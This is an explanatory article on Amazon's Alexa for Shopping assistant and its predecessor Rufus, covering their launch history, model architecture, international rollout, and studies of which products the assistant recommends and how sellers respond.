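# Alexa for Shopping, the AI assistant that replaced Amazon's Rufus chatbot

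## What Amazon launched in May 2026

Alexa for Shopping is the AI assistant in Amazon's online store. It answers questions about products in everyday language, compares items, tracks prices, fills shopping carts and can place some orders itself. Amazon announced it on 13 May 2026 as the replacement for Rufus, the shopping chatbot it launched in February 2024.

Alexa for Shopping combines two older products. Rufus supplied information about Amazon's products and each customer's purchases. Alexa+, the version of Alexa that runs on large language models, supplied what customers had said to Alexa at home or in its app. Amazon said in its announcement that a chat with the speaker in the kitchen affects what the store recommends, and that purchases in the store affect how Alexa answers elsewhere.

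Amazon dropped the Rufus name but kept some of the software. Rufus still powers parts of the new assistant, according to the technology news site GeekWire, and the trade publication Chain Store Age describes it as a function within Alexa for Shopping. Shoppers were more likely to notice that the assistant had moved. They previously had to click a blue and orange icon to open Rufus, but the new answers appear by default when someone types a suitable query into the ordinary search bar, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026).

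At launch, the assistant was available only in the United States, where anyone signed in to an Amazon account could use it free in the Amazon Shopping app or on the website. They did not need an Echo smart speaker, the Alexa app or a paid Prime membership. Rajiv Mehta, Amazon's vice president of conversational shopping, told Axios that the rollout began on the day of the announcement (*Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping*). Amazon expected to reach all US customers within a week.

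The third place was the Echo Show, an Echo with a screen. Its users previously had only a limited shopping interface, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. Now they could browse the whole Amazon store by voice or touch. Amazon's announcement refers simply to "Echo Show devices", but GeekWire reported that the full store would come first to Alexa+ customers with the latest Echo Show 15 and 21, and to other models later.

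Many of the features Amazon listed as new were extensions of what Rufus could already do. Price history, for instance, grew from 30 and 90 days to a full year. Other features let shoppers have the assistant do things for them, such as refill a cart every month or buy from other retailers' websites.

### Search, language models and agents

Online stores have traditionally relied on keyword search. A shopper types "AA batteries", and the software finds and ranks listings that match those words. This works well for people who know the name of what they want, but badly for someone who types "something to keep soup hot until lunch for a six-year-old", because the listing for the right product, a small insulated food jar, may contain hardly any of those words.

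A large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, can bridge that gap. Its training lets it connect soup for a child's lunch with a small, insulated container whose lid a child can open. But the training text was collected at some earlier date, so the model by itself has no information about what a particular jar costs today or whether last month's buyers complained of leaks, though it may still produce a fluent answer to either question.

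The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first fetches relevant documents and the model writes its answer from them. Suppose the shopper asks whether the jar leaks. The software looks up the product listing and the customer reviews that mention the lid, and passes them to the model with the question. The model might then reply that most reviewers found the lid tight, but several had trouble after putting it in the dishwasher. The answer can still be wrong if the software fetches reviews of a different jar or the model misreads the right ones. Amazon warns customers on its help page, *About Alexa for Shopping*, that the assistant "may not always get things right".

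All of this is advice. A shopping agent is software that also carries out steps of a purchase for a person. In one of Amazon's examples, a customer asks the assistant to add a certain bottle of sunscreen to the cart if the price falls to $10, but only if they haven't bought it in the past two months. The software has to monitor the price, check the order history and then act, possibly weeks after the conversation ended. The customer still reviews the cart and pays in this case, but other functions place the order too. How much an agent may do before a person has to approve it therefore varies by function. An outside agent, run by another company, can also visit the store's website on a shopper's behalf.

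### From Alexa to Alexa+

Amazon introduced Alexa in November 2014 with the first Echo speaker. People used it by voice, mostly for short household requests such as setting a timer, playing a song or controlling the lights. It could also reorder products from Amazon. The original software worked best with commands close to those its designers had planned for, and it was poor at holding a conversation.

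Alexa+ was Amazon's attempt to fix that with generative AI. The online retail publication Digital Commerce 360 dates its launch to February 2025, and T3's *Alexa Plus is now your personal shopper on Amazon too* gives the same month for the announcement. (PPC Land puts the announcement in August 2025, during the early access programme, which seems to be a mistake.) People without Prime initially had to pay $19.99 a month for it. According to PPC Land, Amazon ended early access in the United States on 4 February 2026 and made Alexa+ free for all Prime members there. By then Amazon had also announced it for Samsung televisions and BMW cars.

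In May 2026, Amazon made Alexa for Shopping free to everyone with an account, a slightly odd choice given that the assistant is built partly on Alexa+, which Amazon had asked people outside Prime to pay for. The free portion helps people buy things from Amazon. For other requests, such as setting a timer or turning on the lights, the assistant may redirect customers to Alexa.com or the Alexa app.

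Alexa+ reached other countries later. It had "only recently arrived in the UK", through an early access programme, when T3 wrote about the American shopping launch in May 2026. *Alexa.com is officially live in the UK* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that the browser version followed in July. Early access in Japan began on 29 October 2026.

Alexa+ had shopping features well before the merger. A customer could ask it to show a type of item under a given price or, in an example from Amazon's *Shopping with Alexa+*, to name the basic supplies for an overnight camping trip and add them to a list. Amazon had also added a shopping hub to the larger Echo Show screens in the United States and Canada, with recent orders, live order information and shopping lists. *Alexa+*, an article on the German technology site heise online, described the hub as part of an effort to encourage spending. Amazon therefore had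 two AI assistants that could help customers shop, Rufus in its store and Alexa+ in the home.

### Two assistants without a shared memory

Those two assistants did not share memory or context. Mehta told GeekWire that, as a result, Amazon saw customers begin a shopping "mission" in one place and start it over in another. Someone who had talked through a camping trip on an Echo had to explain it again to Rufus. Mehta wanted shoppers to be able to continue a conversation with Amazon without having to remember where they had started it.

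In one of Amazon's examples, a parent brainstorms ideas for a school science fair with Alexa on an Echo and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day, the parent asks the shopping app for supplies for "my science fair project that we talked about", and the assistant suggests materials for a volcano. In another example, information passes from the app to the Echo. A shopper finds a laptop in the app, thinks it too expensive and sets a price alert. A few days later, the Echo announces that the price has dropped, and the shopper buys the laptop by voice.

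A third example shows how the memory could be useful even when the customer doesn't mention an earlier conversation. The customer types "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" into the search bar, without naming the brand. The same customer had earlier used Alexa+ on an Echo Show to look for detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. The assistant infers the brand from that conversation instead of having to ask, and offers troubleshooting steps for a drying problem.

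These scenarios come from Amazon's launch material, so they show what Amazon designed the assistant to do but not how often it succeeds. The problem is plausible, but Mehta gave GeekWire no figure for how many shoppers had been starting over, so its size is hard to judge. GeekWire also saw a commercial motive that Amazon's examples leave out: people had begun to ask ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for shopping advice, and Amazon wanted to keep both the research and the purchases on its own platforms.

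According to Amazon's help page, the assistant's shared memory covers the store's website and app, Echo devices, Alexa.com, the Alexa app, Fire tablets and Fire TV. The assistant draws on the conversations of whichever profile is logged in.

### Other countries

Alexa for Shopping was at first available only in the United States, while Rufus was already available in other countries. Amazon extended Rufus's price history to a full year in the United States, Britain, Canada and India on 1 May 2026, less than two weeks before the merger, according to PPC Land. When Alexa for Shopping expanded abroad, it therefore often reached stores whose customers already had Rufus.

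In the United Arab Emirates, Amazon introduced only a beta version for selected customers, who could use it to research and compare products in the app and on the desktop site. It did not yet connect to Alexa devices. Amazon promised that the assistant would become more personalised and more connected "in the future".

Most of the expansion came within a few days in November. By 11 November, the assistant was available in Italy as "Alexa per lo Shopping" (Sky TG24, *Alexa per lo Shopping arriva in Italia, cos'è e come funziona*, 2026) and in Mexico as "Alexa para Compras" (Ramírez, *Alexa para Compras llega a México*, 2026). Canada, Germany, Austria and Japan followed on 12 November, and France had it by 16 November. Boero's *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France* (2026) describes it as free for all signed-in customers. It was also free in the other countries where it launched in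 November, as in the United States.

The free features varied by country. Canadian customers received a full year of price history, according to *Amazon Launches Alexa for Shopping in Canada* (Blake, 2026), and could have the assistant fill their carts and buy essentials, according to *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (MobileSyrup, 2026). In Germany and Austria, the assistant could put the usual household goods in the cart, but the customer still had to complete the purchase. *Alexa für Shopping* (Hesse, 2026) adds that price alerts at a level the customer chooses and better personalisation across devices would follow only in the coming weeks and months. The price alerts had been part of the American launch in May, and personalisation across devices was Amazon's main argument for merging the assistants. German customers did get some personalisation at once, since the assistant can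 take earlier orders and conversations with Alexa+ into account.

The Japanese launch looked most like a name change. According to CoRRiENTE's *Amazon、AIショッピングアシスタント「Rufus」を「Alexa for Shopping」に刷新* (2026), Amazon renamed Rufus and began offering it as part of Alexa, as a step towards an assistant that shares information across devices. Japanese shoppers could see only 30 or 90 days of price history, the same range American shoppers had before the spring. Alexa+ had been open to Japanese users for just two weeks, so few of them are likely to have had many conversations with it that the shopping assistant could draw on.

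### Ordering by text message

At the end of October 2026, Amazon updated the assistant so that it could create and edit gift lists and handle problems with orders, according to Europa Press' *Amazon actualiza Alexa para que pueda crear y editar listas de regalos* (2026). On 6 November, Amazon announced a larger change that would let US customers shop by text message.

After an invited customer accepts Amazon's terms and links a phone number, the assistant appears in the phone's contacts as "Alexa Shopping", according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026). The customer can then text it as they would a person. *Amazon convirtió a Alexa en un contacto más de tu teléfono* (Fabbretti, 2026) gives an example of a single message that asks for dog food, a birthday present and kitchen paper. The customer can also send a photo of a recipe and have the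 assistant add all the ingredients to the cart, according to *Amazon debuts text-to-shop AI agent feature* (James, 2026). Customers can also track prices by text and see products from other retailers.

The assistant can complete a purchase by text as well as prepare it, according to the Reuters story carried by Coglianese (2026) in *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa*. This makes the US text service a more capable shopping agent than the full app in Germany, at least in the version Amazon launched there.

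Amazon first offered shopping by text to a small group of invited customers and planned to add millions more over the following weeks. Walmart had started a similar service, Text to Shop, in 2022. By 17 November, Amazon was offering $5 off a customer's first order by text, according to a promotion posted on the deals forum Slickdeals (sarcasmogratis, 2026, *Alexa Shopping via Text Offer*).

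## Rufus from 2024 to 2026

Amazon opened Rufus to a small group of US customers in February 2024, as a beta test in its mobile app. Amazon named the chatbot after a dog that came to the office every day in the company's early days with its editor-in-chief and principal engineer, and liked to sit in on meetings, according to The Basis Point's *Amazon’s ‘Rufus’ AI named after a team member’s dog*.

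Amazon said at the time that customers in the test could type or speak a question into the ordinary search bar, and a chat box would open at the bottom of the screen. Swiping the box down brought back the usual search results. In May 2026, Amazon presented the search bar as a new place to ask questions, although customers in the test had already asked Rufus questions there.

Amazon expanded Rufus to all US customers on 12 July 2024, just before its annual Prime Day sale, according to PPC Land. By then, customers opened Rufus with an icon and could use it on desktop computers as well as in the app. Amazon said customers had already asked it tens of millions of questions. The company later launched beta versions in Europe.

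At first Rufus mostly gave advice. It could explain what to look for in headphones, or turn "cold weather golf" into a list of base layers, jackets and gloves. On a jacket's product page, it could tell a customer whether the jacket was machine washable. By July it could also look up when a parcel would arrive or when the customer had last ordered sunscreen. Amazon's examples of comparisons were all between kinds of product, such as gas and wood-fired pizza ovens, rather than particular models. Neither announcement mentions Rufus filling a cart, watching a price or placing an order.

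Amazon warned customers about errors from the start, and asked them to rate answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down.

### Amazon's own model

Amazon trained the language model for Rufus from scratch, mostly on shopping data, whereas companies usually build a specialised chatbot by adapting a general-purpose model. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus*, an account from the team that built it, lists the training material: the entire Amazon catalogue, customer reviews, customer questions and answers from product pages, and public web information. The team controlled how much each source contributed.

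Amazon explained the reason for this in November 2025. It had first considered existing models, but most did badly on its shopping tests, and others were larger, slower and more expensive. Amazon didn't need a model that was good at many subjects.

Rufus also used retrieval-augmented generation, fetching reviews, catalogue entries and community answers. It could also query the store's internal systems. According to Amazon Science, this was difficult because the relevance of each source depends on the question. For example, reviews are probably the best evidence on whether a jacket runs small, while the listing should be enough to establish what it is made of.

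Rufus used a separate model, the query planner, to work out what the customer wanted. The planner classified the question and helped with retrieval. The main model could not start writing until the planner had finished, so a slow planner delayed every answer. For Prime Day 2024, the planner had to finish within 300 milliseconds, according to Amazon's *How Rufus doubled their inference speed and handled Prime Day traffic*.

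Language models normally produce text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model. Amazon sped up the planner by adding small layers that predict several future tokens at once. Each layer produces a few candidates for its position. The software arranges these in a tree of possible continuations, checks them together and keeps the most promising combination. Amazon reported that this doubled the planner's speed and halved its running cost.

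In the same post, Amazon said the load on Prime Day was millions of queries per minute. These can hardly all have been conversations with Rufus. A few days earlier, Amazon had said that customers had asked Rufus tens of millions of questions since February, and at the Prime Day rate they would have asked that many within an hour. The planner also processed keyword queries, so ordinary searches may account for much of the figure.

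Amazon ran Rufus on Trainium and Inferentia, two families of chips it designs. It used more than 80,000 of them for Prime Day, according to AWS, its cloud computing business. Amazon said these chips made Rufus 4.5 times cheaper to run than the other options it had evaluated, and that customers could start getting a response in less than a second. Amazon did not name the other options, and AWS has a reason to publish flattering comparisons because it rents the same chips to other companies.

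The team also changed how the chips batch requests. Servers often process several requests together, and a short answer about a phone case may keep its place in the batch after it is finished, until a long answer about cameras is also complete. Rufus's servers used continuous batching, which let them start a new request as soon as any request in the batch had finished.

The customer sees the first part of an answer while the model is still producing the rest. Along with the words, the model produces markup, or instructions for how to display each part of the answer. Other software then fills in data from Amazon's internal systems, a step that Amazon's engineers call hydration. Dejan's *Rufus*, an analysis by a search marketing firm, lists prices, shipping details and deals among the data filled in, although Amazon has not published the format. Hydration should make a wrong price less likely,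 since the model doesn't have to produce the number. But the model still writes the sentences around the price, so an answer could show the correct price of a blender and be wrong about what the blender can do.

Amazon later used customers' thumbs up and thumbs down ratings to train the model through reinforcement learning, adjusting it to make it more likely to give the sort of answer customers rated well. These ratings are a rather weak check on accuracy, because someone who hasn't bought a product yet can judge whether an answer is clear and relevant, but usually not whether it is true.

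### The move to several models

In August 2025, Amazon described Rufus as powered by its custom-built model. The model had become so complex that Amazon was developing ways to run it across several machines at once. By November, Rufus used several models, including the custom one.

Amazon wanted Rufus to handle longer conversations and problems that take several steps of reasoning. Training a new version of its own model could take weeks or months, while other developers were releasing more capable models faster. Amazon therefore turned to Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that hosts models from many developers behind a common interface, so a team can try a new model without rebuilding much of the software around it. Amazon said the change made development more than six times as fast, but it made that claim in a post that also recommends Bedrock to potential customers.

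The late-2025 version of Rufus used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models, and the custom model based on Amazon's store. According to Amazon, a router chose among them in real time for each type of query to balance capability, speed and answer quality. A question such as "what is the wattage on this drill?" could go to a small, fast model, while planning a camping trip called for more reasoning, several rounds of conversation and perhaps a web search.

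Amazon has not published the router's rules. According to Dejan, the sizes of the custom models and the method for ranking retrieved documents also remain private. Outsiders therefore can't tell from these documents which model wrote a particular answer, or whether Claude handles most of Rufus's conversations or only a few difficult ones.

The models received information in two ways. If the software recognised a question about past orders, it could send the customer's order history to the model along with the question. This saved a second call to the model and made the result more predictable. In other cases the model could call a tool to get more information, for instance by searching the current product catalogue. Tools also allowed Rufus to take actions, such as adding an item to a cart.

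For questions about products and trends, Rufus also retrieved material from publications including *The New York Times*, *USA Today*, *Good Housekeeping* and *Vogue*. Another tool, Amazon Nova Web Grounding, found and cited web sources. Amazon said this significantly reduced defects in the answers, but gave no error rate from before or after. Amazon measured accuracy partly by having a language model grade the answers. It also tracked response times, how often customers came back and how many turns a conversation took.

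### One question through the system

The table traces one of Amazon's sample questions for Rufus, "Does this blender crush ice?", through the late-2025 system. The middle column combines Amazon's posts from 2024 and 2025, and the right-hand column covers the gaps between them.

| Step | What Amazon has described | What is inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks on the blender's page | Rufus can answer questions about the product the customer is viewing | The app presumably sends the product's identity with the question, to give "this blender" a meaning |
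| The query planner classifies the question | The planner did this in 2024, before the main model wrote anything | Amazon probably kept a similar step after it added the Bedrock models |
| The router picks a model | It chooses among Claude Sonnet, Nova and the custom model, and small models can handle simple product questions | This question probably counts as simple |
| The software gathers evidence | It uses the listing, customer reviews and community answers | It probably favours passages that mention ice, but Amazon has not published the ranking method |
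| The model writes the answer | It uses the retrieved material, and the text appears as the model produces it | Amazon has not explained how the model weighs one source against another |
| The software adds store data | It fills in the model's markup from internal systems | The answer may include a link or a product card, or only text |

How the system weighs its sources could matter a great deal for this question. For example, a seller might claim that a blender crushes ice, while most reviewers only make smoothies with it and three say that ice broke the blades. The system could retrieve all of this correctly and still answer with a plain yes, whereas a careful salesperson would mention the three reports of broken blades.

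### The additions of late 2025

On 18 November 2025, Amazon announced more than 50 technical upgrades and new features for Rufus. Four of them changed what a customer could do with it, and Amazon presented them in this order:

1. Account memory let Rufus use details from a customer's shopping and earlier conversations. If the customer had mentioned a golden retriever that sheds, an answer about a robot vacuum cleaner would bring up pet hair.
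2. Photo search let customers upload a picture of a stained rug and ask how to clean it. They could also photograph a handwritten shopping list and have Rufus put the items in the cart. Both worked only on iPhones at first.
3. Price tracking showed how an item's price had moved over 30 or 90 days, and customers could set an alert for a price they were willing to pay.
4. Automatic buying let Prime members have Rufus place the order once the item reached that price.

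The language model plays a limited part in automatic buying. It interprets a request such as "Buy these headphones when they're 30% off" and creates a record in a price alert service. According to Amazon, conventional software then manages the record and acts on it. The model could misunderstand the request and record the wrong headphones or price, but it does not decide each day whether to spend the customer's money.

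By this point Rufus could do much of what Amazon later advertised under the Alexa name. It could reorder the ingredients for last week's pumpkin pie and put them in the cart, help with returns, and show products from other retailers. According to PPC Land, Amazon announced Scheduled Actions on 1 May 2026, only 12 days before the launch of Alexa for Shopping, which prominently featured these recurring instructions.

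### Renamed or replaced?

Amazon has given two slightly different accounts of what happened to Rufus on 13 May 2026. Its announcement that day and its help page describe a merger with Alexa+. But Amazon has added the line "On May 13, 2026, Rufus was renamed Alexa for Shopping" to the top of its older article about Rufus.

Amazon has since used the new name for the period before the change as well. In an article it updated in October 2026, Amazon said that Alexa for Shopping had been helping US customers "since launching in February 2024", which is when Rufus launched. When it introduced the assistant in the United Arab Emirates, Amazon gave the number of people who had used Alexa for Shopping in the previous 12 months. The name was only a few months old, so that number must include people who used Rufus.

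Much of the press reported that Amazon was ending Rufus. CNBC's *Amazon Ditches Rufus Chatbot, Launches Alexa Shopping Agent in AI Strategy Pivot* said Amazon was "axing" the chatbot. eWeek's *Amazon Debuts ‘Alexa for Shopping’ with Price Tracking, Product Comparisons* (2026) described Amazon as retiring the tool, but added that many of its capabilities remained in the background. Despite its headline, MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* explained that the change was mainly to the branding and interface.

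Amazon said the new assistant kept existing capabilities including photo search, deal finding, price alerts, automatic buying and package tracking. Chain Store Age's *Amazon enables conversational shopping via Alexa voice assistant* reported that Amazon was phasing out Rufus as a separate chatbot, but customers can still type into a dedicated chat window, which they now open through a cursive letter A.

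Modern Retail's *Why Amazon discontinued its AI-powered Rufus chatbot for Alexa shopping agent* found that the new assistant looked very similar to Rufus in practice and mostly packaged features Amazon had been testing or releasing over the previous months. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent analyst who follows Amazon, called the change "a graduation party for Rufus" because Amazon still labelled Rufus a beta after more than two years.

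It is unclear how much of Rufus's underlying technology remains in Alexa for Shopping. Amazon named no language models in its launch announcement. The article with the line about renaming still describes the router, Claude Sonnet, Nova and the custom model, which suggests that Amazon kept that design. But most of the article dates from November 2025, and Amazon may not have revised that part.

"Renamed" describes the change to the shopping functions fairly, and better than "axed" does, but it leaves out the return to the search bar and the memory shared with Alexa+, which Rufus did not have. The word fits better in Japan, where little else changed at first.

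Amazon explained why it wanted a single assistant, but its announcement gives no reason for choosing the Alexa name over Rufus. Kaziukėnas suggested two reasons to Modern Retail: the assistants increasingly did the same things, which made separate names hard to justify, and Alexa was much better known. Chief executive Andy Jassy's annual letter to shareholders had hinted at Amazon's preference. The 5,000-word letter, largely about AI, mentioned Alexa six times and never mentioned Rufus.

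Martin Peers of The Information compared the change to Google renaming its Bard chatbot Gemini, and predicted in *Amazon’s AI Shopping Overhaul* that few people would remember Rufus in a year. Unlike Gemini, Alexa was an existing name with a history in shopping, and not a very successful one. In 2018 The Information reported that only 2% of people with Alexa devices had used them to buy something by voice that year, a figure that Amazon disputed. Kaziukėnas saw the new assistant as a second chance for Alexa to become a true shopping assistant.

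## AI answers in Amazon's search bar

Shoppers no longer have to click an icon to get an AI answer, but not every search brings one up. Daniel Rausch, an Amazon vice president who works on Alexa, told Bloomberg that whether an answer appears depends on how the shopper structures the search. Someone who types "pants" or "bananas" goes straight to the product listings.

It is not entirely clear whether this works outside the Amazon Shopping app. Amazon's announcement describes search-bar questions in the app, and its feature guide still did so in late October, but Bloomberg described AI replies on the website as well. Shoppers can also speak their requests, which the software transcribes and handles as if typed, according to Amazon's *About Voice Shopping*.

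### Four searches

A search for "toilet paper" returns the usual list of brands, as Tuohy (2026) reports in *Alexa is moving into Amazon.com*, an article for The Verge. AI still helps to produce this list. Before the merger, Amazon said that it no longer just matched keywords but tried to work out what the customer wanted to buy, and that it used signals such as reviews, price, delivery speed and return rates to help it show suitable products.

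A shopper who types "What's a good skincare routine for men?" into Amazon's search bar gets a written answer. A list of products would be a poor reply because a routine involves several products used in a particular order. Amazon has not published the full answer, but its pictures for a similar question, about planning a unicorn-themed birthday party, show planning advice and product recommendations.

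When a shopper types "Breville Barista Express vs Pro" into Amazon's search bar, Alexa for Shopping compares the two espresso machines. An ordinary search would probably find both, but the shopper would have to open two pages and look for the differences.

The answer to "Where is my order?" is in the customer's account. Amazon gives the example "where are my AA batteries?", which is harder because "AA batteries" could also be a product search. The assistant replies that the batteries the customer ordered will arrive by 5 p.m. that day. According to Amazon's feature guide, by the end of October the assistant could also handle more than 100 everyday actions on request, such as skipping a repeat delivery or checking a gift card balance.

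### A list or an answer

Amazon has disclosed little about how the software tells these searches apart, beyond saying that it recognises when someone is asking a question. Judging by Amazon's examples, the software probably doesn't rely on question marks or on question words such as "where". The Breville search has neither, and another example gives a dishwasher error code in a plain statement.

*Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a scheme that classifies shopping searches as navigational, informational or a mix of the two. Serial numbers and requests for customer support count as navigational, while product types and attributes count as informational. The scheme doesn't show which searches need a written answer, since "toilet paper" would count as informational even though the shopper only wants a list of products.

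Three years before the launch, *Generate-then-Retrieve*, a paper by Amazon researchers (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2023), described a system that could show an entry from a store's frequently asked questions above the products. One example search was "apple tv bluetooth", which a person might type to buy something or to find out how to connect a pair of headphones.

Their system ran the product search every time. Meanwhile, a trained language model classified whether the search could also express a question. If so, a second model rewrote it as a full sentence, such as "How do I connect a Bluetooth device to my Apple TV?" The system then found the closest stored question and showed its answer with the products. To train and test the classifier, the team used 18,972 labelled searches, of which 5,562 expressed a question.

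The classifier mattered because few searches were questions. If the system had shown an answer for every search on the large shopping site in the study, 98% of the answers would have been irrelevant. Compared with simple keyword matching, the classifier raised precision, the share of flagged searches that really were questions, by 80 percentage points. It lowered recall, the share of real questions it caught, by only three points. It also cut computing time by about 95%, because most searches skipped the later steps.

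The researchers then collected feedback from US shoppers for a month, and 71% of the displayed answers received a positive response. They counted by search query, and feedback was optional, so the share of shoppers who found their answer helpful may differ.

Amazon has not published anything showing that Alexa for Shopping uses this classifier, and the new assistant can do much more than look up stored answers. But it presumably faces the same trade-off. Answering too often pushes products down the screen for people who only want to buy something, while answering too rarely shows products to people who want to know when their parcel will arrive. Chen and colleagues warned that showing more answers leaves less room for products, particularly on phones, and can reduce revenue. This matters particularly to Amazon because most of its advertising revenue comes from sponsored listings in search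 results, according to Modern Retail.

The software can also return both search results and an answer from Alexa. Rausch told Tuohy that if someone searches for the best headphones for travel, the store sorts the results by features useful to travellers and Alexa answers the question as part of the same experience.

Another approach, which Kuzi and Malmasi proposed in *Bridging the Gap Between Information Seeking and Product Search Systems* (2024), is to suggest questions to people who type keywords. Both worked at Amazon, and Malmasi had co-written the 2023 paper. They argued that shoppers may not know enough to ask the right question, and that combining answers and product search in one interface might not be intuitive. In their proposal, someone typing "juicer" might see "What features should I look for when buying a juicer?", while someone viewing a particular juicer's page might see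 "Are the parts dishwasher safe?"

Typing "kids night light" into Amazon's search bar now brings up suggestions such as "Which kids night light brands offer the best quality?", and clicking one opens a chat with the assistant, according to Intentwise's *How Alexa for Shopping is changing Amazon product discovery*. Customers may need these suggestions for a while, because they have spent years searching by keyword. Amazon's Rajiv Mehta said that they "know what to type and they know what not to type", but he expects more of them to type whatever they want.

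### Overviews, comparisons and guides

Even for keyword searches in the app, Alexa for Shopping can put an AI-generated overview at the top of the results that briefly summarizes the product category and what to look for. Amazon has not said which searches trigger one. At launch, it said that millions of customers already had the overviews and that it was extending them to all US shoppers. Its feature guide, updated on 29 October, repeats this, so either the rollout was still going on or Amazon had not revised that line.

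Overviews on product pages cover a single item. Amazon's announcement doesn't list their sources, though Tuohy mentions overviews generated from customer reviews. An older feature, review highlights, is easier to check because it uses only reviews and lets shoppers tap on an aspect such as "speed" to see how many customers mentioned it, whether they liked it and some of what they wrote.

Shoppers can select several products in the search results, and the assistant compares their features, prices and reviews side by side. Amazon gives the example of comparing boots on weight, waterproofing and other features. A product page may also have a "Compare with Similar" button, which lets the assistant choose the other products. This matters to sellers because the assistant can introduce competitors to a shopper who was looking only at their product, whereas a shopper who selects products in the search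 results has already shortlisted them.

Custom shopping guides are for bigger or less familiar purchases. A customer might ask "What should I consider when shopping for a surfboard?", and the assistant produces a guide that compares features, prices and reviews based on what matters most to that customer. Amazon already offered ready-made guides to categories such as televisions, area rugs and dog food, which explained the main features and confusing terms. A custom guide can also cover a project that needs many kinds of product, such as a home photography studio.

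These guides draw on the web as well as Amazon's store. That could help when, for instance, sellers don't mention a common problem with a type of surfboard. In its descriptions of the feature, Amazon doesn't explain how the assistant chooses websites or what it does when a website and Amazon's customers disagree.

### Which products the assistant names

The main measurement since the launch comes from Autopilot, a company that helps brands appear in AI recommendations. In May and June 2026, Autopilot compared 12,810 of the assistant's recommendations with Amazon's ordinary search results, according to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon's AI Doesn't Read the Rankings*. It ran 1,963 product searches that named no brand, such as "queen mattress", and asked the assistant the matching question for each, such as "what is the best queen mattress?"

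They found that 63.9% of the recommended products were outside the top ten unpaid results, and 40.9% did not appear on the results page. The assistant could therefore recommend products that few shoppers would have scrolled far enough to see.

The headline figure depends partly on how many recommendations the team requested. For *The Third Shelf* (2026), MerchantSpring ran the searches by hand and kept asking the assistant for more options, up to ten. About 55% of its first recommendations came from the top ten unpaid results, but only about 18% of its eighth recommendations did. Most shoppers probably don't ask for that many, so the answers they see are likely to overlap with the unpaid results more than the headline figure suggests.

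Even so, a high rank gave a seller no guarantee. On average, the assistant named six or seven products per search, and the totals imply that two or three of them came from the top ten. It therefore left out seven or eight of the ten highest-ranked products. (MerchantSpring also reports that a top-ten product had only about a 6% chance of appearing in the assistant's results. The totals imply about 24%.)

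The share of recommendations that came from the top ten varied by category. It was about 53% for supplements, against an average of 36%, and lowest for clothing. Christian Umbach, Autopilot's chief executive, thinks this is because Amazon personalises clothing more, but the study can't test that because it used only one US account. The share from outside the top ten was higher for long, specific searches, at 80.2%, according to Wu (2026), in *Amazon Alexa for Shopping*.

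Autopilot and Marketplace Pulse see an opportunity here for products that don't rank well. But according to MerchantSpring, every product the assistant recommended was in stock and had a rating of at least 4.0. Wu adds that the recommended products on the first page had about 3.5 times as many reviews as the others there. Amazon displayed a median of 3,000 purchases for them, compared with 900 for the others. These comparisons leave out recommended products that weren't on the first page, and little-known brands would most likely be among those. They also don't show that reviews or sales caused the recommendations, since good products tend to get both.

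### What the model reads

Wu notes that Seller Central, Amazon's website for sellers, doesn't fully explain why the assistant did or didn't recommend a product. Sellers can, however, change some of the text that the model is likely to read.

Like Rufus, Alexa for Shopping probably draws on product listings and customer reviews. If a shopper asks for a flask that fits a car's cup holder, a listing that describes the flask as "great for travel" doesn't answer the question. Wu suggests giving specific facts, for example that the flask fits cup holders up to 3.2 inches wide.

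Many listings lack such facts. Umbach told MerchantSpring that clothing listings often have only three to five bullet points of generic phrases. Amazon has shortened the maximum title length but added a field of up to 125 characters for highlights such as waterproofing. Most listings waste this field, according to MerchantSpring.

Sellers had begun rewriting their listings for AI before the merger. Briefly's *How Amazon sellers are rewriting product listings*, a summary of a Modern Retail article, says they were adding conversational language and details of how people use a product. Some reported more traffic and sales afterwards, but the increase could have come from a sale price or a busy season rather than the new wording. Amazon simply advised sellers to keep product information factual and up to date.

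Sellers have less control over reviews. If several buyers mention that a flask leaks, the assistant can repeat the complaint in a summary to people who would never have read those reviews. The seller might solve this by improving the lid, but not by rewriting the product description.

### Sellers' worries and Amazon's case

Sellers also worry that fewer people will reach listings further down the page. An overview at the top of a phone screen leaves less room for products and may satisfy shoppers before they scroll. The Autopilot study recorded which products the assistant named, but not how many clicks or sales the others lost.

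Evidence from other assistants suggests that products benefit from being named in an answer. *Straight to the Product* (2026) linked people's conversations with AI assistants to their later browsing at twenty large retailers. On 44% of the days when people viewed a product page at a store the assistant had named, they viewed a product from their own answer, compared with 1.5% for products from a similar answer given to someone else. Some people may already have had the product in mind when they asked. The percentages may also not apply to Amazon's assistant, because the study covers general assistants and Amazon's users are already in the store.

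Some sellers complained about diverted customers even before the assistant reached the search bar. In *Is Rufus undermining Amazon sellers?*, a post on Amazon's own forum, the user Seller_sFmjpoQ8knrS0 described putting one of their own products in the cart as a test and seeing Rufus offer alternatives. The seller was spending thousands of dollars a month on advertising to get shoppers to that point, and suspected that Rufus was partly responsible for a sharp fall in sales. One test can't establish that, but suggesting a cheaper alternative may help the shopper and still lose the seller a sale.

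Amazon argues that its store has too many products for lists alone to work well. A physical shop might stock five to ten coffee makers, while Amazon has many more. Doug Herrington, who runs Amazon's stores business, keeps a Sears catalogue from about 1910 in his office to illustrate the problem. It listed roughly 20,000 items, and a catalogue ten times as thick would have been impractical to post to customers. Herrington thinks ordinary search results would also have worked poorly with ten times as many products, whereas a customer can describe the socks they want and let the assistant search for them.

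This is plausible, and the battery question shows an obvious saving. The evidence is weaker for choosing a product. Amazon's account of Herrington's argument gives no figures for how long people take to find something with the assistant or with ordinary search. The Autopilot study shows that the assistant can find products deep in the catalogue, but not whether shoppers preferred them to the ones at the top of the list.

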